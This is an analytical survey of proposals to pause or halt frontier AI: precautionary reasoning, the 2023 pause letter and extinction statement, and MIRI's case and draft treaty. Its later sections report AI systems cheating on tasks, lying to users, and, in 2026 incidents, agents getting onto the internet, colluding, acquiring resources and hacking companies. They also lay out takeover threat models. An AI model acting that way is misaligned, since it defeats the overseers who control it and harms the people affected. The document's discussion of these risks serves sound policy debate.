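# Calls to Pause or Halt Frontier AI

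## What a halt asks for and the precautionary reasoning behind it

Calls to pause or halt frontier AI are proposals to stop building the most capable general-purpose AI systems for a while, until it is safe to continue, or permanently. "Frontier AI" means the most capable systems at any given time and the training runs that produce them. Most of the proposals stem from the fear that people could not control superintelligence, a future form of AI that would substantially outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Since March 2023, scientists, campaigners and some legislators have put forward versions ranging from a six-month pause to a permanent halt.

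People use "pause", "halt" and "ban" loosely, but the terms are most clearly distinguished by how the stop ends. A pause is short or has a stated length; the open letter of March 2023 asked for six months. A halt has no end date and lifts only when stated conditions hold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of this kind, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group. The Statement on Superintelligence of the same year uses the word "prohibition", but it also calls for a halt, because its signatories would allow development to resume after scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. A ban has no provision for lifting it.

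Pauses, halts and bans are at the strict end of a scale of responses to uncertain risk. At the mild end, governments make developers disclose what they are building and how they have tested it. Next is licensing, which requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a system. Then come conditional commitments, under which a developer carries on but promises to stop if a specified danger sign appears, such as a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Pauses, halts and bans differ from these milder measures because no single developer can escape the restriction by behaving well. The ordering is rough, since a licence that requires passing an impossible safety test has the same effect as a halt.

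### Weak and strong precaution

The usual defence of stopping early is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has proved harm. It comes mostly from environmental and health regulation, where waiting for proof had led to harm. For example, by the time scientists had established the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent the damage.

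The weak form of the precautionary principle holds that lack of proof is no reason to wait. Governments adopted a version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that scientific uncertainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The principle doesn't require any particular measure, and a state that merely required AI developers to publish their test results could claim to comply. But it does rule out the common argument that policymakers should set catastrophic AI risk aside because nobody can quantify it. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) responded to commentators who make this argument. He replied that governments already act on pandemics and climate change using estimates that are partly guesswork.

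Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, an activity may not go ahead until someone has shown it to be safe. Its best-known statement came from a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote that the burden of proof should fall on whoever proposes an activity and not on the public. In ordinary regulation, by contrast, the state must show that something is dangerous before it can forbid it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, developers have to meet some threshold of evidence, and the real dispute is over where that threshold lies. The entry rejects the common criticism that the principle demands absolute certainty and would therefore stop everything. Shifting the burden of proof also gives companies a reason to look for hazards, which they may prefer not to know about if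 their products count as safe until proven otherwise.

On its own, strong precaution supports licensing. Justifying a halt requires the further claim that no developer could currently meet any reasonable threshold. Someone can accept that developers bear the burden of proof and still reject that claim.

### Sunstein's objection and his narrower principle

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, is the best-known critic of strong precaution, though he also defends a limited version of it. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he argued that the strong form gives no guidance because it forbids every course of action, including inaction. Long testing of new medicines protects some patients from bad drugs, but others die waiting for good ones. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. If a speculative risk is enough to forbid an action, a halt on AI is forbidden too, because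 people may die whom the technology would have saved.

Defenders of the precautionary principle answer that Sunstein attacked a version few people hold. Most formulations apply only to severe threats, and the harms of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. The reply is good when a halt costs money and the alternative is extinction. It is weaker when opponents of a halt also predict catastrophes, such as secret programmes run by reckless governments, because the severe threats on each side then have to be compared.

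Sunstein's own replacement, which he defended in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), covers only worst-case scenarios whose outcomes may be catastrophic. He gave three grounds for taking precautions in these cases: people sometimes fail to grasp the expected value of catastrophic losses; politicians put off precautions that cost money now and pay off in the distant future; and risk, where one can put probabilities on the outcomes, differs from uncertainty, where one knows what might happen but not how likely it is. In a companion article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he added that regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. A halt fits that description fairly well, since society can still build the system after waiting but may not be able to go back once it has built it.

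Under uncertainty, one possible rule is maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives the example of two options, one that ends with either $100 or being shot and another that ends with either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people with no idea of the odds would take the $50 option. But maximin can also be absurdly cautious. Between an option worth 7 or 6 and another worth 15 or 5, it selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Following John Rawls, Gardiner therefore restricts the rule to cases where reliable probabilities are missing, the threat is credible, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum.

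The restriction about gains is the hardest to satisfy for AI. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He adds that the once-standard examples for maximin, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date. Yet he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable where the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and "wait and learn" would be imprudent, and he counts AI among these cases. He does not say that the measure should be a halt. Tokson also starts from maximin and ends up supporting SB 1047, a California bill of basic safety requirements.

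### When waiting is better

A small calculation, with illustrative numbers, shows what a case for waiting has to establish. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if developers build the system now and q the chance if they build it after a halt. Let G be the gain from success, L the loss from catastrophe and D the cost of the delay. Building now has an expected value of (1 − p)G − pL. Waiting has an expected value of (1 − q)G − qL − D. Subtracting one from the other, waiting is better when

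(p − q)(G + L) > D.

With G = 1, L = 10, D = 0.1 and p = 10%, waiting is better if a halt would reduce the risk by more than about 0.9 percentage points. If a halt would halve the risk, to q = 5%, the left side is 0.05 × 11 = 0.55, and waiting is clearly better. At q = 9.9%, the left side is only 0.011, so waiting is worse.

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that, as a rule of thumb, the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The rule is right about p and L, and it is a reason to pay attention. Whether to halt also depends on the difference between p and q. If L rises to 1,000, as it might for someone who counts all future generations, even the drop from 10% to 9.9% justifies waiting. But if q equals p, no value of L justifies a halt.

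Nobody knows these probabilities, which is the attraction of rules like maximin that do without them. The same figures show how little maximin helps here. Suppose developers will eventually build the system in either case:

| | Catastrophe only if built now | No catastrophe either way | Catastrophe either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | −10 | 1 | −10 |
| Halt, then build | 0.9 | 0.9 | −10.1 |

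The worst outcome in both rows is the catastrophe. These outcomes differ only by the 0.1 for delay, which is a poor basis for choosing, and without it maximin favours neither option. Maximin would favour a permanent, perfectly enforced ban, provided no other catastrophe as bad remained possible. So maximin is a better argument for a ban than for the halt that most advocates want.

A related rule, minimax regret, does better as long as the table leaves out worlds in which the halt itself causes the catastrophe. A choice's regret in each column is how much worse it turns out than the best choice available, and the rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. Building now risks a regret of 10.9, in the first column, and halting only 0.1, so the rule favours the halt. But if we add a column for a world in which the halt brings on the catastrophe, perhaps by giving a careless developer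 the lead, the maximum regret from halting rises to 11.1 and the rule favours building. The choice of rule matters less than which columns one finds credible, which again depends on what a halt does to the risk.

### The cost of delay

The example assumed that D was small. The strongest argument that it is large comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) starts from the 170,000 people who die every day. If aligned superintelligence, meaning superintelligence that reliably does what its developers or users intend, could cure disease and ageing, then each year of delay would lead to up to 62 million preventable deaths. Bostrom compares developing AI to the choice of a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects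 the comparison with Russian roulette.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone, it therefore raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, meaning x is below about 97%.

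Few people propose never, so his timing model is more to the point. In it the risk starts at p₀ and declines at a rate r as safety research advances, while people go on dying at a yearly rate m₀, which a successful launch would cut to m₁. The best time to wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. If research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a wait of about seven years for a starting risk of 50%, three years for 20%, and five weeks for 10%. Very slow progress also favours an early launch, because waiting then buys little.

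Those waits are short partly because of a simplification. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% a year to match the 40 years of remaining life. But 170,000 deaths a day among some eight billion people is under 0.8% a year, since most people's risk of dying comes late in life. At that lower rate, the formula's five-week wait at 10% risk becomes roughly five years, or somewhat less after allowing for the population ageing in the meantime. That is still short of decades, but much closer to what the more moderate campaigners want.

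Bostrom also counts only the interests of people now alive. He leaves for later work the view that gives weight to future generations, on which extinction is a far greater loss. He says that the models do not imply any particular policy. His slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. During that pause, researchers can study the actual system and safety work goes fastest. Anyone who thinks a finished system would be dangerous even while its developers were still testing it will want the stop to come earlier, and much of the disagreement with advocates of a halt is about this question of timing.

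He also lists ways a pause could raise q. Work could move underground or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive once it ends. A pause that comes too early could make people unwilling to accept a later one that would do more good.

### Four questions for every call

What is stopped, who must stop, until when, and who enforces it? The calls in the following sections differ on all four.

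Proposals for a halt often define what must stop by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Compute measures capability only roughly, because better algorithms and data can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. A cap on compute therefore does not stop progress by itself, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, so some proposals also restrict research.

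A halt may apply to one company, one country or everyone. A leading developer can pause alone, without any new law, until a rival catches up, but Bostrom estimates that current leads are a few months long.

A halt could end on a fixed date or when a set condition is met. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers can spend the halt preparing to race on the day it expires. A condition such as expert agreement that the danger has passed follows the actual risk more closely, but governments may not want to leave the decision to a council of scientists. Past treaties offer little guidance. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly deal with how a single state may leave.

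Enforcement can rely on a company's promise, national law or inspectors under a treaty. Development continues in secret or in the least cooperative states if enforcement is loose. Strict global enforcement leaves nowhere for development to continue, and Bostrom fears that a temporary halt could then become permanent.

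## The 2023 pause letter and the statement on extinction risk

The idea of pausing AI reached a wide public through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. FLI published it on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. FLI called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" immediately and for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly.

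During those months, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outsiders would audit them. Any system that followed the protocols would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is the standard of proof in criminal trials, and here it puts the burden on developers, as strong precaution does. The only precedent the letter gives, the OECD's AI Principles, is much weaker. The principles require only that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk", and a regulator can think a risk reasonable without believing that anyone has ruled it out.

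The letter did not say what should happen if six months passed and no protocol met the standard. It said developers should build powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Taken literally, that condition has no deadline, so it could justify a halt longer than the six-month pause the letter requested.

The proposed pause would have let companies keep selling their existing products, and the letter encouraged research to make current models more accurate, interpretable and robust. It also asked governments for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and money for safety research. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute conceded that all this would take longer than six months, but hoped that the pause would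 help to create the political will.

### Authors, signatories and precedents

FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. Most signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100*, and the total eventually passed 31,000. The signatories included Musk, Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the philosopher Huw Price and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. A few DeepMind researchers signed, but hardly anyone else from the leading laboratories did.

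Some early signatures on the pause letter were false. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions false signatures for Xi Jinping and for Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who opposed the pause. FLI blamed a leak before publication and began checking signatures. Musk's role also drew suspicion because his foundation was a major donor to FLI and he had left OpenAI on bad terms. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, replied that Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

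The letter argued that societies can stop a technology, citing human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which can make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics. The FAQ added the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. Asilomar is the better match for what FLI requested, because the halt was short and ended with safety rules. The halt on human cloning is closer to a ban, so people who feared that a temporary pause would become permanent could have cited it too.

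### Measuring power and keeping a lead

The letter's phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" has no exact meaning. FLI answered that most researchers accept training compute as a good proxy, so a pause could cover training runs above some threshold, though it named no figure. A threshold would have made it possible in principle to check compliance, but the letter did not explain how.

The Future of Life Institute responded to the worry that rivals would catch up by arguing that six months was too short for that, and that nobody wins by building a system they cannot control. It also suspected that the laboratories would welcome a pause if their competitors had to observe it too. The argument about catching up is plausible, but it depends on the pause staying short. A pause long enough to produce the institutions on the institute's list would have given rivals much more time.

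### The objection from present harms

The letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. FLI used the paper to support a sentence claiming that AI systems have "human-competitive intelligence". All four researchers objected. According to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*, Gebru pointed out that the paper treats this claim as one of the biggest harms of large language models.

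In a joint statement, quoted at length in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four women agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds draws attention away from the companies that are exploiting workers and concentrating power now. The DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* calls instead for regulation aimed at transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter also cites, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that AI does not have to reach human level to worsen dangers such as nuclear war and climate change.

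Tegmark answered that citing researchers means claiming their support for one sentence, not for the whole letter. This does not address Gebru's objection, because she rejected the sentence. FLI replied better on present harms, saying that work on present and future risks is compatible and pointing to its support for the EU's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. The two sides' lists of regulations do overlap.

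They disagree about whether the systems are, or soon will be, as capable as FLI said. If the systems are not, a pause on larger models is aimed at the wrong target. In May 2026, Bender was still describing the companies' warnings as unsubstantiated claims of power, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Her view has become harder to maintain as the models have improved. The complaint about who holds the power does not depend on that view, and more capable systems probably strengthen it.

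### Ng and LeCun: regulate products, not research

Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, and LeCun disputed the premise. They granted that AI had real problems, such as toxic and false output, but thought that it was doing a lot of good and was nowhere near human-level intelligence. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, from April 2023, Ng imagined that reaching human-level AI might take 50 years and asked what a short pause at the beginning could achieve. LeCun compared safety work on such systems to designing seat belts before anyone has built a car. Ng also rejected the comparison with Asilomar because a modified virus could escape from a laboratory and infect people, whereas he saw no realistic way for an AI to escape.

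They objected on practical grounds that companies would not stop voluntarily. Only governments could force them to stop, and Ng's *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023) argued that government intervention would do even more damage to competition and innovation. LeCun accepted regulation of products that reach the public but not of research and development. When an audience member asked what would justify a pause, he answered that a company should withdraw a product if a small trial revealed real harm.

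Russell replied that critics had misread the letter as a ban on AI research (World Economic Forum, *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*). LeCun was willing to regulate product development and described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 that way, so his distinction between research and product development helps his case less than it seems to. The remaining dispute is whether the state should step in before training or only before release. Small trials are enough if failures start small and people can correct them, but not if a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to do irreversible harm, which is the case that worries advocates of a pause.

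FLI admitted that it might be wrong about how soon human-level AI would arrive, but argued that the consequences of being right were serious enough to prepare for. AI has since advanced far faster than a 50-year timeline would suggest, which has badly weakened this part of Ng's and LeCun's case.

### Could a pause backfire?

The most fully developed criticism came from Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher who took catastrophic risk seriously. In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing the most good, held a debate on pausing AI. Belrose's contribution, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), argued that a pause would make catastrophe more likely. In terms of the earlier calculation, she believed q, the risk after a pause, would be higher than p, the risk without one.

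She first argues that safety researchers work by trying a method, seeing how the model misbehaves and correcting it. A pause at GPT-4 would confine them to models that she thinks they could already align fairly well. She sees the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a natural experiment in which the field, with no general-purpose system to study, produced theories that she considers mostly useless or misleading.

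Her second mechanism is hardware overhang, a stock of better computing power that builds up while developers are barred from using it for larger models. Belrose assumed that the performance a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it had between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much performance after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, capabilities would jump, and researchers would have little time to notice and fix faults.

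Under the same assumption, hardware would improve much less during the six-month pause that FLI requested. Six months is a fifth of a doubling period, so the improvement would be a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15%. Companies could also stockpile chips during the pause, but only six months' worth of purchases. Overhang is therefore a weak objection to the letter, though it is a serious objection to a halt lasting decades.

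She also expected that if only some Western countries paused, the least cautious researchers would join laboratories elsewhere, perhaps remotely, and illegal projects would rent computing power abroad. Other governments would take the chance to get ahead. Companies in the pausing countries would look for loopholes, such as training models that had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently. She thought a worldwide pause very unlikely, and feared that enforcing one would require a global authority capable of permanent tyranny.

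The blogger Scott Alexander collected several participants' answers in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. One response to the point about safety research is to pause later. In what Alexander calls a surgical pause, the leading developers stop just before their systems become dangerous and use their lead to study safety on capable models. If the nearest rival is two years behind, they can wait almost two years. This answers Belrose's objection fairly well, though developers would have to recognise when to stop and know how large their lead is. Others doubted her evidence that alignment was going well. A model that gives polite answers may simply have learned what its trainers reward, and its good behaviour would then reveal little about what it will do when nobody can correct it.

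To address the shift to careless developers, David Manheim, another participant, proposed pausing only until regulators were in place and restricting chip exports to countries that refused to regulate. He argued that arms-control treaties and the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals had done some good without perfect compliance and without leading to tyranny. Rob Bensinger of MIRI (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, also wanted a multilateral agreement. Belrose replied that calling a national pause a stop-gap does not mean that an international agreement will follow. That is a fair reply to anyone who would settle for a national pause, but against those who want only a multilateral one, she has to rely on her fear of tyranny. Alexander found this unconvincing, arguing that treaties usually fail because states don't sign or keep them.

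Nobody in the debate defended the simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. Alexander called the pause a watered-down compromise between positions that people did hold. He wrote that most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. If so, companies could have complied without changing their plans, and the pause would have had little effect, good or bad.

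### After six months

No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Anthropic's spokesperson welcomed the debate but did not commit the company to anything. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. In May 2023, two months into the proposed pause, Google said it was training Gemini, its next large model.

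When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute accused companies of "recklessly rushing" ahead in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). It credited the letter with starting a global conversation and pointed to a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress and polls showing public alarm. It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused, since ChatGPT had already put AI in the news. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed, saw plenty of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the institute, said he had signed to make experts' fears widely known and was delighted with how well the letter had done that.

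FLI asked governments to register large concentrations of computing power, audit powerful systems and license their deployment only after developers had proved them safe. These measures are milder than another six-month pause, which FLI did not demand, but they keep the burden of proof on developers, as the letter had.

Musk incorporated a new AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter and announced it publicly in July 2023. It released a chatbot, Grok, that November. His conduct illustrates the weakness of voluntary restraint, because someone can want everyone to stop and still build if others continue. It is not evidence that the letter's argument was wrong. Bengio and Russell kept pressing governments to act.

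### The statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. In a single 22-word sentence, CAIS wrote that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had backed the pause. Bengio and Russell signed both documents. Musk did not sign the statement, as Meyer (2023) noted in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, and neither did Meta's leaders.

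The sentence was deliberately short. In *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, said that a long list of interventions would dilute the message. He wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about specific dangers and remedies, and to let industry leaders say in public what they had said in private.

An opponent of a halt could sign the statement without inconsistency because it calls the risk a priority but doesn't specify a remedy. Governments likewise treat pandemics as a priority without closing every virology laboratory. Altman favoured licences for the makers of the largest models and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. A developer may also believe that extinction is possible and that the best protection is for careful companies to stay ahead. Meyer's less flattering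 explanation was that the statement advertised the technology's power while committing its makers to nothing. The signatures fit both explanations equally well.

Advocates of a halt cite the statement because it makes the risk of human extinction from AI hard to dismiss. In April, LeCun had said that few people really believed in AI wiping out humanity. After 30 May, critics who called the idea a fringe belief had to explain why the heads of three leading developers had signed the statement. Under the restricted forms of precaution that Gardiner and Sunstein defend, only a credible threat can justify costly measures, and the signatures are some evidence that this threat is credible.

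The signatures on the 2023 statement on extinction risk are weaker evidence of the risk's size than of its existence. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign as readily as someone who puts it at 50%, because the statement gives no probability. It also doesn't estimate how much a halt would reduce the risk. To use the statement as an argument for a halt, advocates must add that developers cannot make these systems safe while they continue to build them. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement while running their companies on the opposite assumption.

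## MIRI's case for an international halt

MIRI spent most of its history on technical alignment research before turning to policy. By April 2022, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer expected that research to succeed. Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls the post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as the institute's new strategy. A week after the pause letter of March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in TIME magazine that he had not signed it because a six-month pause was far too short. He wanted an indefinite worldwide stop to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and thought that states should be prepared to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

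In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it had changed course the previous year and listed policy as its first priority and research as its last. In May 2024 it said its aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI writes that it would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, and uncomfortable ruling out its arrival in the next year or two.

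### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the full case in their September 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anybody builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone will die.

MIRI's case begins with how developers make AI systems. Instead of writing a modern system's behaviour line by line, developers run an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs score well. Yudkowsky and Soares call this growing an AI instead of crafting one, and hardly anyone disputes the description. Engineers can read the weights but cannot reliably tell from them why the system produced a particular output.

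Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training does not determine which goals a system ends up with. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. Their main analogy is evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy. Humans then invented sweeteners with no calories, which someone who knew only what evolution had rewarded would not have predicted. A system trained to be helpful could likewise end up pursuing something that merely resembled helpfulness during training.

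Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with such goals would defeat humanity even if it hated no one, because people use resources that it could use and might build a rival to it. They cannot say how it would win, but they compare it to a strong chess program, which people can expect to win without being able to predict its moves.

MIRI also thinks there would be no second try. Engineers usually make things safe by studying failures, but AI developers can test alignment methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone. They must then rely on those methods for the first time with a system strong enough to do so.

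The authors are close to certain of their conclusion, so they do not need a precautionary rule. If building superintelligence kills everybody, comparing expected values is enough to favour stopping. But the conclusion is sensitive to small doubts about the claims behind it. The claim about how developers train AI is undisputed. If a reader gives each of the other three a 98% chance of being true, assuming that the preceding ones are, the argument implies a 94% chance of catastrophe. At 80% each, the chance is 51%, and at 50% each, it is 12.5%.

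### Critics of the book

The newsletter Changing Lanes objected, in its *Book Review*, that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must want anything. When it reposted the review, it added some evidence against its own position. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time when they read that a negative grade would mean "punishment" for a transcript's author, and 3% of the time when they read that a positive grade would. The models acted on something like a preference, but a preference for sparing others is very different from a wish to take over, and it may well have come from training.

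The philosopher Will MacAskill thought that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had not dealt with the differences between evolution and training. Developers can look inside a model and test it partway through training, if imperfectly, whereas natural selection involved no such checks on human brains. In the discussion of *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he said he was disappointed because he had hoped for the strongest version of the book's arguments. His point about evolution is good, but it helps only as far as the developers' tools work. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft treaty, point out that current models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. This behavior is good evidence that alignment is imperfect, but much weaker evidence of the kind of misalignment that would end in a takeover.

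The chance of a second try depends partly on how suddenly capabilities arrive. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier found the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing. She argues that their scenario requires a radical break between the first human-level AI and everything before it. If progress is gradual, developers will see smaller failures first and can learn from them. Her review attributed an extreme version of this break to the authors, in which an AI improves itself explosively. Replying to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she conceded that this wording was inaccurate but stood by the underlying point.

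Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that even gradual progress crosses the line between "could not kill us" and "could" only once. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien, 2026), published a year after the book, points to that summer's incidents at OpenAI, in which AI agents got onto the internet, worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and hacked other companies. The incidents support Yudkowsky and Soares by making misaligned behaviour much harder to dismiss as speculation. They also support Collier, whose view would predict that people would survive such incidents and could study them, although *One Year Closer* says that OpenAI did not even partly admit what had happened until the end of July.

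Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers stories where readers would expect evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, laid out the book's claims and the evidence for each to stress-test a method for checking whether decision-makers understand a safety case. They found that under great uncertainty a case may have to rest on structural and theoretical arguments instead of measurements, but that those arguments still need a basis in fact. By that standard the complaint is half right, because the book cannot offer measurements of a system that does not exist yet, but its near-certainty needs a firmer basis than an analogy with evolution.

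*A Reply to MacAskill* also argued that compounding doubts weaken the optimists' case, because racing to superintelligence ends well only if several things all go right, and it is hard to be more than 90% confident that they all will. MacAskill answered in the comments that the book does not argue from a 10% risk, and that he knew of nobody who put the risk at 10% and also thought a global moratorium was the only viable way to reduce it.

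### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's governance team, share much of the book's pessimism, but they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at every task.

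Scher and colleagues reject licensing as an alternative. They argue that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI, so a regulator could not reliably decide which systems deserved a licence. Much of their case depends on this claim, and a reader who thinks alignment is going fairly well will not accept it.

The draft agreement defines superintelligence, unusually, as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. If a developer exceeded the agreement's limits without permission, the parties would assume that it was trying to build a superintelligence, and the developer would have to prove otherwise.

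The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other powers could join later. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of a technical body that ran the agreement day to day. An earlier text on the book's website, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, relied on a more centralised international authority, whereas the November 2025 version leaves most of the checking to the American and Chinese governments.

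The limits on training depend on compute. The last column assumes 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that developers use to train AI:

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed methods | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, unless the technical body grants an exemption | More than two years |

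People could go on using existing models, including larger ones, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI's team says that it would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but that developers learn what a system can do only after training it. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, and today's frontier models are trained with far more compute than that. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. The team compares the world to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead and should brake.

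Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. States would have 120 days to register all larger clusters and move them to these sites, where inspectors would use cameras, power readings and repeated test runs to check what the chips were doing. Large data centres are easy to find from their size and power use, and new chips are fairly easy to track because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Small clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and MIRI admits that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips.

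Parties could also request a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could veto one on its own territory. The other country would still have its satellites, spies and whistleblowers, and a veto would itself look suspicious. Even so, the veto power leaves an odd gap in an agreement meant mainly to reassure two governments that distrust each other.

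Enforcement would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, states could sabotage AI projects by cyberattack, seize chips or bomb data centres, including those of countries that never signed the agreement. The other parties would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression if it was necessary and proportionate. This is Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal with procedural limits. The attacking state would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was gone.

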